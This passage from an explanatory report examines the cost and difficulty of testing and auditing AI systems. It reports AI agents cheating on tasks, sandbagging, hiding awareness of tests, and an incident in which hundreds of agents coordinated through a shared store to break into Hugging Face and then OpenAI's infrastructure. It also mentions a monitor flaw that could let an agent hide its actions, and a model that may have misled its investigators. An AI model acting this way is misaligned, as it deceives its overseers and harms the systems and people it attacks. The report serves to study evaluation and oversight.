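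The estimates differ so much because few of METR's tasks take people eight hours or more. The point where its fitted curve crosses 50 per cent therefore depends largely on the verdicts on a handful of runs. If those runs count as successes, the curve crosses 50 per cent at task lengths far beyond those the suite can measure reliably.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. A reviewer who reads a transcript closely can usually decide whether the model broke the rules, but the transcript doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task without breaking them. METR also thinks the rate of cheating depends partly on the wording of its own prompts and task instructions. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

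An earlier test went more smoothly and shows how review ordinarily works. In November 2025, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and people read those and confirmed cheating in 14. Marking those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

Staff also read many of the failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Removing those tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, which undid most of the first correction. METR calls this second procedure highly biased, because reviewers who read only failures can find only errors that lowered the model's score. Reading the successes just as closely would remove the bias but would require more reading. For Codex-Max, none of these corrections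 changed METR's conclusion about risk.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so reviewers have to look for this in transcripts too. METR thought Codex-Max could easily tell when it was doing a METR task and so might have sandbagged. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. People read 30 of them in full, and the monitor checked the other 51 and flagged seven, all of which were false alarms. METR found no sign of sandbagging but said there might not be direct evidence even if the model had done it.

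The evidence on Sol was harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that Sol said far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, but OpenAI warns in its own documentation that the model may also have recognised them without saying so. Counting such remarks more carefully would not show which explanation is right.

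*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a ready-made scanner for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The scanner is a prompt that has a language model label each transcript yes, no or unsure, and record separately whether the signs appear only in the tested model's private reasoning. This speeds up the search for remarks about testing, but the evaluator still has to estimate how the model would behave without the suspicion. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described this to Axios as a tough spot for testers. More realistic tests may reduce the suspicion, but building them takes labour.

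### Red teamers and content reviewers

Skilled red teaming can take only a few weeks. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The testers found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. At 40 hours a week, the first took 120 hours of work and the second took 240. People with the right skills and access are probably scarcer here than time.

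People who review harmful content work under very different conditions. Abeba Birhane, who led several of the dataset audits, told TIME that repeatedly looking at gruesome images made her feel awful. She used to enjoy working in cafés but had to stop because of what was on her screen. She also said that companies' efforts to filter data and train models to behave greatly harm underpaid workers, often in poorer countries. Wilson and colleagues' survey of Kenyan data workers is consistent with this.

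This evidence, one researcher's interview and one survey in a single country, is good evidence that the work distresses people and that some of them are badly paid for it. It can't show how many develop lasting psychological problems, or whether red teamers, who have to think up harmful requests as well as read the answers, are affected differently. That would require following workers over time and comparing them with people in similar jobs who aren't exposed to harmful material.

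Software can spare people from viewing some abuse images, as it did in Thiel's search of LAION-5B, but a person still has to view any that are not yet catalogued.

### What a machine grader saves

The case for using machines is strongest where there is too much for people to read. In one case study, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests, many of them the length of dozens of pages. If they averaged 30 pages of 500 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour for each, or more than three working years for all 6,390. At the $100 an hour that METR offered its contractors, this would cost $639,000. Having a model read them once would cost about $1,900 at the September 2025 price of Claude Opus 4.1, and far less with a cheaper model.

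The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, decided that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes having three language models review each transcript instead. Each model also receives the original score, information about the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. It returns the categories that apply, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports any case whose average confidence is at least 5.

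Much of the expertise goes into that list of categories and examples, which people have to write for each benchmark. They also have to find out how often the grader is wrong. METR (2025) had no reliable set of examples to test its monitors against, so it published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of the runs by hand. On those, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the runs with cheating or sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

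Suppose that 100 runs in 10,000 involve cheating. If a monitor catches 85 of them and also flags 495 honest runs, people read 580 transcripts instead of 10,000. The monitor misses the other 15 cases of cheating. The saving matters less for rare failures. In the 30,000 clean trials that support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, the same false-alarm rate would produce 1,500 false alarms. At an hour each, reading them would take one person nine months of work.

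Real sandbagging may be harder to catch than the examples in MALT. METR found no severe natural cases, so it used runs in which it had told models to sandbag, and the models were often obvious about it. METR warns that some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript. It also says a good result on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

AISI also uses a monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked how often it missed cases that people had identified, but it still calls the resulting rates lower bounds.

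Asking the model would take less labour than either method, but AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a study by Thaman in which 72 per cent of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would miss the other 28 per cent.

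AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. It says that cheating delays reliable results because it requires extra checking, and can in the worst case invalidate the results, as happened with METR's test of Sol.

### How often machines and people agree

Several papers from 2026 report high agreement between machine graders and people. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes an AI system for analysing brain scans, checked 272 of its automated grades by hand, a random fifth of the total, and confirmed 96 per cent. The 11 disagreements were all about degree, and none changed whether a claim counted as supported.

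*Hippo* (2026) tested a harder judgement: whether a model could tell genuine successes from flukes in web-browsing tasks that an automatic checker had accepted. Two people labelled the same 200 transcripts, and the model matched them on 183 (94 per cent) of the 194 where they reached the same clear verdict. For tasks on a map website, agreement fell to 85 per cent. Leaving out the six unclear cases makes sense for measuring the model's errors, but an evaluator in practice has to decide those too.

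High percentages can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined an automatic label for whether an agent's run included any verification. In 75 of 81 cases the human reviewer said no, so a program that always answered no would have been right 93 per cent of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

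*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the verification label it was 0.29, compared with 0.89 in *Hippo*. When two people labelled another set of transcripts, their agreement with each other was also only 0.29. A better grader can't fix that, because the people haven't settled what they are looking for.

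For another label in the same paper, the reviewer agreed with the automatic label on all 67 transcripts. But the reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all the labels for each transcript in a single step, which the paper says favours agreement. An independent check takes longer because the reviewer has to form a judgement before seeing the machine's.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports a blind check on 30 transcripts divided among three graders. One grader agreed with the human in 7 of 10 cases. With so few cases, its true agreement rate could be from about 35 to 93 per cent. The sample also deliberately included borderline cases, which would lower the agreement rate. The paper presents the check only as a way to catch serious faults. It attributes at least one disagreement to the human misreading the instructions, so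 the human labels needed checking too.

### Automated auditors

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the conversation as well as the grading. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user while the model under test responds. Another model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as flattery or compliance with harmful requests. A person who used to write and hold each conversation can now describe what to look for and have the tool produce hundreds of conversations.

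*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found, however, that audit results can change with the background information the auditor model receives. Some auditors also refused certain tests, which left gaps in the comparison. Three judge models scored every conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for cheating and 0.75 for flattery. Two of the judges ranked the conversations very similarly, while the third agreed much less with either. An evaluator who had used only the first two would have thought the scores more reliable than they were. Even close agreement between models wouldn't prove them right, since they may make the same mistakes.

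Software can look for faults in the tests too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists flaws that scanners can reveal, such as letting an agent access the correct answers or guess every possible one. A scanner can find these flaws only if an agent has exploited them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared an automated audit of one benchmark with 24 problems that experts had already found. The audit matched 17 to 20 of them exactly, depending on which model judged the matches, and at least 23 in part. That is impressive, but the comparison doesn't show whether the audit's other findings were real, so people would have to check those.

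### Choosing the question and checking the grader

Automated tools now do much of the reading and first sorting, and write some of the conversations, but they do less to decide what counts as a failure. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that condenses a long transcript into an outline with links to the original, but the user supplies and defines the categories it uses to classify what the agent did. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* summarises advice from CAISI, AISI and other evaluators, who recommend repeated rounds of designing and validating a scanner. A new benchmark or a new kind of cheating can require more rounds.

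The largest published attempt to delegate the reading to a model was an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had over a thousand transcripts, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, which produced well over a thousand pages of reports.

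These reports were long, hard to follow and often poor at picking out what mattered. The team tried to check them but had to trust much of their content. It missed some errors for a while and expects that others remain. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running on Sol, so it was partly investigating itself, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them.

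Sampling still worked well for one narrow question, which was how much of the activity the team's transcripts covered. The team drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its source, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity. But careful reading would not have solved every problem, because about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of some of the agents' actions. The false records the team found were small and easy to spot.

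Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. They also say that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI help. METR estimates in The Decoder that a full investigation, including tracing the behaviour to its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

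## Working from outside: access, time and legal risk

The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had much less to work with than OpenAI's own staff, and most outside auditors are in a similar position. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things that developers have and outsiders often lack: the model, its training data, internal documents, logs of how people use it, expertise, computing power and the software for running tests. Outsiders often lack time before a release as well. Some of these gaps prevent an audit, while others add labour because the auditor has to work out from a model's answers what the developer could look up.

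### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the investigators, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for two days at the end of July. They returned for two days from 5 August and two more from 15 August, because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their first reports. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they stayed until ten each night.

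The two sides had agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the period the team could examine, which ended on 13 July. This period excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team also could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out. An investigator who can query a model can put it back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it still attacks. Because the team could not do this, it had to infer the agents' motives largely from their recorded reasoning.

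They still established a good deal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on them found that they shared a software store with other agents and began leaving messages there. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right ones. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

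About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. One agent organised much of the work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the team picked at random, 9 had received jobs that traced back to it. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team understood how the agents organised themselves only on its last day, so the two days OpenAI originally offered would probably not have been enough.

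Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, but the team's remit did not include checking it. According to The Decoder, METR had also called for investigations of serious incidents to examine how an agent's motives arose from its training, but the training incidents were out of scope here. The team had little power to insist on more. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, did not even require OpenAI to report the attack, because its definition of a "critical safety incident" centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

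OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed the team to print 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning; the private version had more than 100. The team could say publicly whether the redactions mattered, and it said they removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR's relationships with AI companies were a subtler influence, and their effect is harder to assess. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with these companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

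In the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system described earlier, the outside evaluators got deeper access, including to internal code and documents, but could publish less. They found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

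The Hugging Face investigation also used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, ten times what the Princeton team first spent on testing nine models. If the three investigators worked 14 hours a day, they put in 252 hours on site, which would cost about $25,000 at METR's contractor rate of $100 an hour. Even with a lot of extra work off site, most of the cost was computing, so the audit was not labour-intensive in the economist's sense. But an outside group could hardly have repeated it without the developer's help.

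### What each kind of access is worth

Companies resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and private information, so it matters how much access improves an audit. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this with simulated audits whose correct findings they already knew. In place of an auditor, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to produce the finding using only the information a real auditor with a given level of access would have.

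At the lowest level, the probe receives only the model's answer. At the next, it also receives the scores or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels reveal the model's internal activations (the numbers each layer of the network computes), starting with the layer closest to the output and working back towards the input. The team combined each level with different numbers of queries and different sizes of probe, and ran each combination 64 times.

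| Audit task | Models under audit | Queries or transcripts | Size of the probe, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

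Access to the model's internals hardly helped with the first task. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This is what one would expect, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor could even do without a probe. If the model gives yes-or-no predictions and the auditor sends *n* queries, half for each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most

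√(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)) = 1/√*n*,

or 0.1 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. An auditor with 10,000 queries needs no view inside the model for this question.

The second task simulates a dishonest developer. For example, when the auditor asks about one person, the developer returns the model's response for a similar person who gets the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

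Probes given only the model's answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. For this question, more queries could not replace access. But even with full access the average was only about 0.69, so an auditor would still often have been wrong.

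Lie detection fell in between. Access to one internal layer raised the probes' scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. More transcripts could therefore make up for most of the missing access, and a developer that revealed a single layer would give the auditor nearly all the benefit of internal access. On the Mistral model, however, deeper layers kept improving the score. Probes given only the text of replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model could be wrong for another.

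These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's question) tells the model to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. Probes for two of the models did no better than guessing when the model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie. Auditors rarely know in advance how a model will deceive, so 0.67 is probably a better estimate than 0.99 of how well the probes would work in a real audit.

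The simulations leave out much of what makes a real audit laborious. In the first two tasks, the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs. To learn the first task, the probes trained on 1,155 models whose gaps the researchers already knew, and an outsider would have to build or obtain a similar collection. The charts of trade-offs between resources use the best of the 64 runs, which a real auditor could not identify. "Compute" here means only the size of the probe, so the finding that it seldom matters much does not apply to the cost of running agents or analysing thousands of transcripts.

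The highest access level also excludes the model's weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a team with access to both found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days rather than weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model, and the developer limits the traffic on it, so they soon reach the limit and can't finish a large evaluation before release.

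Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 times takes 30,000 clean trials. That means running 60 trials an hour over three weeks of continuous testing, or more than 400 an hour over three days. Reading the answers at a minute each takes 500 hours, which is three working weeks for four people or three days for 21. Few testing groups have 21 trained readers available for a release.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get little time and limited access because companies share their unreleased models voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on the companies' "good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should examine a model before training or internal tests, when a dangerous one could already do harm. Earlier access would also give testers more time, but developers would have to agree to it.

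Government testers depend on the same goodwill. The UK's AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, the first time Anthropic had left it out. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, Politico's sources said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models from foreign partners until US authorities had tested them. ITPro asked both companies to confirm this, but neither had done so when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI still had access to some new models, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but its staff could not make up for a lack of access to a model by working more.

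Smaller institutes may take part in a test without running the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In an exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. It therefore isn't clear that the institute could repeat the test alone.

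Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Those that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access were at most partly independent. They count free credits from a company as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them. By that standard, METR had only partial control of the computing for its Hugging Face investigation.

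### When the party with less must prove more

In court, an outsider who cannot get enough evidence loses. US law on discrimination at work has three steps when an employer's practice looks neutral but affects groups differently:

1. The claimant shows that outcomes differ between groups, usually with statistics.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant proves that the employer could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative, without undue hardship.

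The third step is the most expensive when the practice is an AI model. The "resource-information asymmetry" described earlier does the most harm here, because the claimant may have to build a rival to a commercial model without its training data.

Cen and colleagues describe the result as a Catch-22. A claimant can't justify a request for access without evidence, and the evidence is in the system the other side controls. They reviewed 24 proceedings in which people asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples. Courts declined to order its disclosure in 21 of them. In one California case, the court thought published studies of the program were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies.

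The defence in the New Jersey case could also cite FST, a similar program whose code another court had ordered released. An audit of that code had found an undocumented choice to ignore some of the DNA data, which overstated the likelihood of guilt. That audit therefore made the next one easier to obtain. These disputes were over DNA software, and courts may treat requests about language models differently.

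Even a party that wins access may have to do the work itself. In its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times got two virtual machines on which to search OpenAI's training data for its articles. It had spent more than 150 hours on the search when programs and results on one machine disappeared. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the system. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to say which articles it had used, and OpenAI objected that this amounted to nearly 500 million separate requests.

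Under the approach that emerged, the newspapers supply web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI searches for them. This may miss articles that other sites have paraphrased or republished in part, but it leaves most of the work to the party that knows the data. Cen and colleagues recommend this kind of bargaining more generally. For example, a developer that won't hand over its model might instead provide better documents and enough computing power for systematic tests.

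*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* offers a much cheaper way to carry out the third step in discrimination cases. On a chart of a model's prediction error against its gap between groups, the lowest achievable error for each size of gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A contested model well above the curve could have been fairer without becoming less accurate.

Finding the curve normally requires training many models as large as the contested one. The paper derives a formula for the curve's shape, so a claimant can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and extend it to the larger size. The claimant still needs the defendant to supply a small sample of the training data, the size of the contested model and the amount of data used to train it. The method covers one measure of fairness and one of accuracy, and the experiments used artificial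 data. A judge would also have to accept a curve fitted to small models as evidence about a large one.

### Legal and career risk

Some outsiders audit systems without asking permission, by collecting data from a website or opening test accounts. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) discusses the consequences they can face. Meta took action against researchers at New York University and used legal threats to press AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, to end a study of Instagram.

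In March 2020 a US court ruled in favour of Christian Sandvig, a researcher who wanted to create fictitious accounts on employment websites to test for discrimination. It held that doing so is not a crime, even if a site's terms forbid it. Sandvig considers the ruling too narrow. A company can still threaten to sue, and a researcher may be unable to afford the case even if they would win it.

University lawyers have little reason to approve a project that might cause trouble, so researchers often go ahead without formal protection. The legal risk is greatest for those early in their careers. A professor with a permanent post can usually count on the university's legal department, but someone on a short contract may not have that support and may need the next contract to stay in the country.

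Companies don't always object to the research. Urman and colleagues report that a large platform told one of them that automated data collection was fine, but its legal department then advised against saying so in a form that a journal could see. Their paper draws on such experiences and on well-known disputes, so it can't show how many audits researchers have abandoned. It also deals mainly with websites rather than language models.

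People who test language models have a similar problem, because red teaming means deliberately sending requests that a developer may forbid. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing access, and cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others for a "safe harbour". This is generally a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It would remove one reason not to start an audit, but it would not by itself provide more time, more computing power or access to the model's internals.

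### Audits by small teams

Outside audits can also be cheap. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a decade of work by the auditing organisation Eticas in Latin America, Africa and Asia, including three audits of systems in use and thirteen lighter assessments of projects such as a landslide warning system in Rwanda. They say small teams did all of it on modest budgets and found important problems in every system, but they give no budget figures for these projects and are reporting on their own organisation's work.

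An audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate, produced findings specific enough to be useful. The auditors had 2,874 patient records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right 67.9 per cent of the time for men but only 39.3 per cent for women. The system was also more likely to miss deterioration in women of that age than in men.

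Another audit examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. Its developers reported a high score, 0.94, on the same AUROC scale. But at the threshold it used for alerts, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

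These audits were cheap partly because the funders of the systems arranged access, and hospitals or government offices had already recorded what happened to the people concerned. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say Eticas had learned where to look from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. The auditors asked how often a system was wrong and for whom. This resembles the first task that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which data mattered far more than access to the model's internals.

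Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and call the AI black box "largely a myth", since auditors mostly need to study outcomes. That seems right for a hospital alert system with years of records. But an unreleased frontier model has no outcomes to study, and a failure that occurs once in a million uses would almost certainly not appear among 2,874 records. Their evidence shows that some valuable audits need little money, but it doesn't cover tests for hidden deception or dangerous abilities.

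Such audits are uncommon even though they cost little. Researchers know of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The institutions that commissioned the audit of the child-risk model received the report in March 2020 and never released it. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the state of Telangana uses to link people's records. It had the resources, but the authorities refused it access, so it published its method and what it had learned about the effects on human rights.

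## Who gets credit for testing and auditing

Auditors get little credit when nobody publishes their report, as happened with the audit of the child-risk model. Credit can mean publication, citations, promotion, pay or public recognition, and a person can get much of one and little of another. The claim that testers get less credit than builders is based mostly on interviews, many of them with people who make datasets.

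### What data workers said about rewards

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research studied data work in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). Data work includes collecting, labelling, cleaning and documenting the data that models learn from. In mid-2020, they interviewed 53 developers, company founders and academics, of whom 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. All 53 were using AI where mistakes could hurt someone, for example in cancer detection or landslide warnings.

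Of these people, 92 per cent described at least one "data cascade", in which a fault in the data causes growing problems later, and 45.3 per cent described two or more. One Indian team that predicted where poachers would strike learned from wildlife patrols, only after deployment, that its data was missing most past attacks. Some cascades took two or three years to discover.

The interviewees said building models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and rarely brought rewards. The paper's title quotes a participant who worked on health care in India. The people who gathered the data had even less reason to take care. One founder recalled a community health worker who lost interest because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good the data were.

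The 92 per cent figure shows that these problems were common in this group, which the team recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals. It doesn't show that poor rewards caused them. Only 32.1 per cent of the interviewees described a cascade that the team traced to conflicting rewards, such as when doctors or patrollers had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, while 54.7 per cent described one that began when a model was used in messy physical conditions, such as when wind had moved a camera.

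The study also didn't cover auditing. Its participants were building AI systems, so it documents a difference in prestige between two kinds of development work. Applying its findings to auditors is an inference, though a reasonable one in some respects. An auditor who finds a fault early prevents a loss that nobody sees, just as a careful data worker does. But auditors can often put their names on a report, unlike a health worker who fills in records properly.

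Even successful dataset makers have complained about their standing. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset makers, found mainly by searching for datasets that were heavily cited or behind large commercial models. Wang, a creator of GLUE, a set of language tests that nearly every paper in the field used for several years, said that the field broadly undervalued data work. Some others described their work as menial. Most of the 47 people Orr and Crawford approached did not take part, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but people this widely cited would seem less likely to feel overlooked.

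### Status and promotion inside companies

The evidence on ethics staff relates more closely to testing. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews with 75 people who work with technology, most of them in companies. Widder often asked which tasks excited them and which felt like a chore. The chore they named most often was the paperwork for releasing a new system, which included ethics questionnaires and often a model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits.

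One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for a single product. Her colleagues then left those steps to her for every later product because she knew how to do them. This would hold her back if her employer promotes people for the models they build, but Widder had no promotion records to check. Filling in a model card is also a small part of testing, and most people would probably find it duller than trying to break into a system.

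Widder found that ethics work gained some standing when people automated and quantified it, so that it resembled engineering. Colleagues took complaints based on personal experience much less seriously. If this holds more widely, a tester who produces benchmark scores will be taken more seriously than one who reports what happened to a particular group of users, even when the second tester has found the worse fault.

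Wei, who has built both models and benchmarks, writes that work on evaluations is "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work". He advises anyone with a new benchmark to win over managers in their own company, since people work on what their managers value. This is one researcher's judgement, but it is the plainest statement about testing itself.

Sambasivan and colleagues proposed that employers count repairing and documenting datasets in promotion decisions, as they do good software engineering. Employers could do the same for testing, but they would need a way to recognise good testing. The number of faults found is a poor measure because it depends on how many faults there were to find.

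### Paying for work that leaves no report

Companies that ask members of the public to look for faults have the same difficulty with pay. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where ordinary users search for harmful outputs from an image generator. Forty-five students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion and wrote 164 reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were much better quality.

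On average, the students explored five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. The ratio varied widely, and many students who tried a lot of prompts but submitted few reports produced findings that professionals singled out as unusually valuable.

The team showed the results to ten people who evaluate AI products in industry. Eight wondered how to define an auditor's productivity or skill. One thought it would be unfair to pay only for reports, but didn't want to pay people who pretended to explore.

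If a company had paid these students $3 a report, the average student would have earned about $16 an hour. A student who submitted nine reports would have earned about $40 an hour, and one who submitted a single report, $4.50. One of the students with a single report also wrote eight comments on other people's findings, which would have earned nothing. The industry evaluators said such comments would help them decide what to fix first.

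An hourly wage would avoid this problem, but the company would then have to check that people were working. Another evaluator suggested bonuses for exploring neglected topics, since more than two-thirds of the labels the students gave to affected groups concerned race or gender. That would encourage a wider search, but someone could spend an hour on a neglected topic and find no failures. That result is still useful evidence, but a scheme that pays per report pays nothing for it.

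This was a short exercise with students, and the industry evaluators came mostly from large American companies. It shows that counting reports misses much of the work, but it can't show how badly companies pay the auditors they hire. Birhane has asked that researchers who examine disturbing datasets, many of whom have insecure jobs, get access to counselling and pay that matches their contribution. None of these studies compares their pay with that of people who build models.

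### A conference track for tests

NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences on machine learning, used to accept very few papers about data. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) counted fewer than five a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They partly blamed reviewing rules designed for papers on algorithms. For example, reviewers weren't supposed to know who had written a paper, but researchers often can't share a dataset without revealing who made it.

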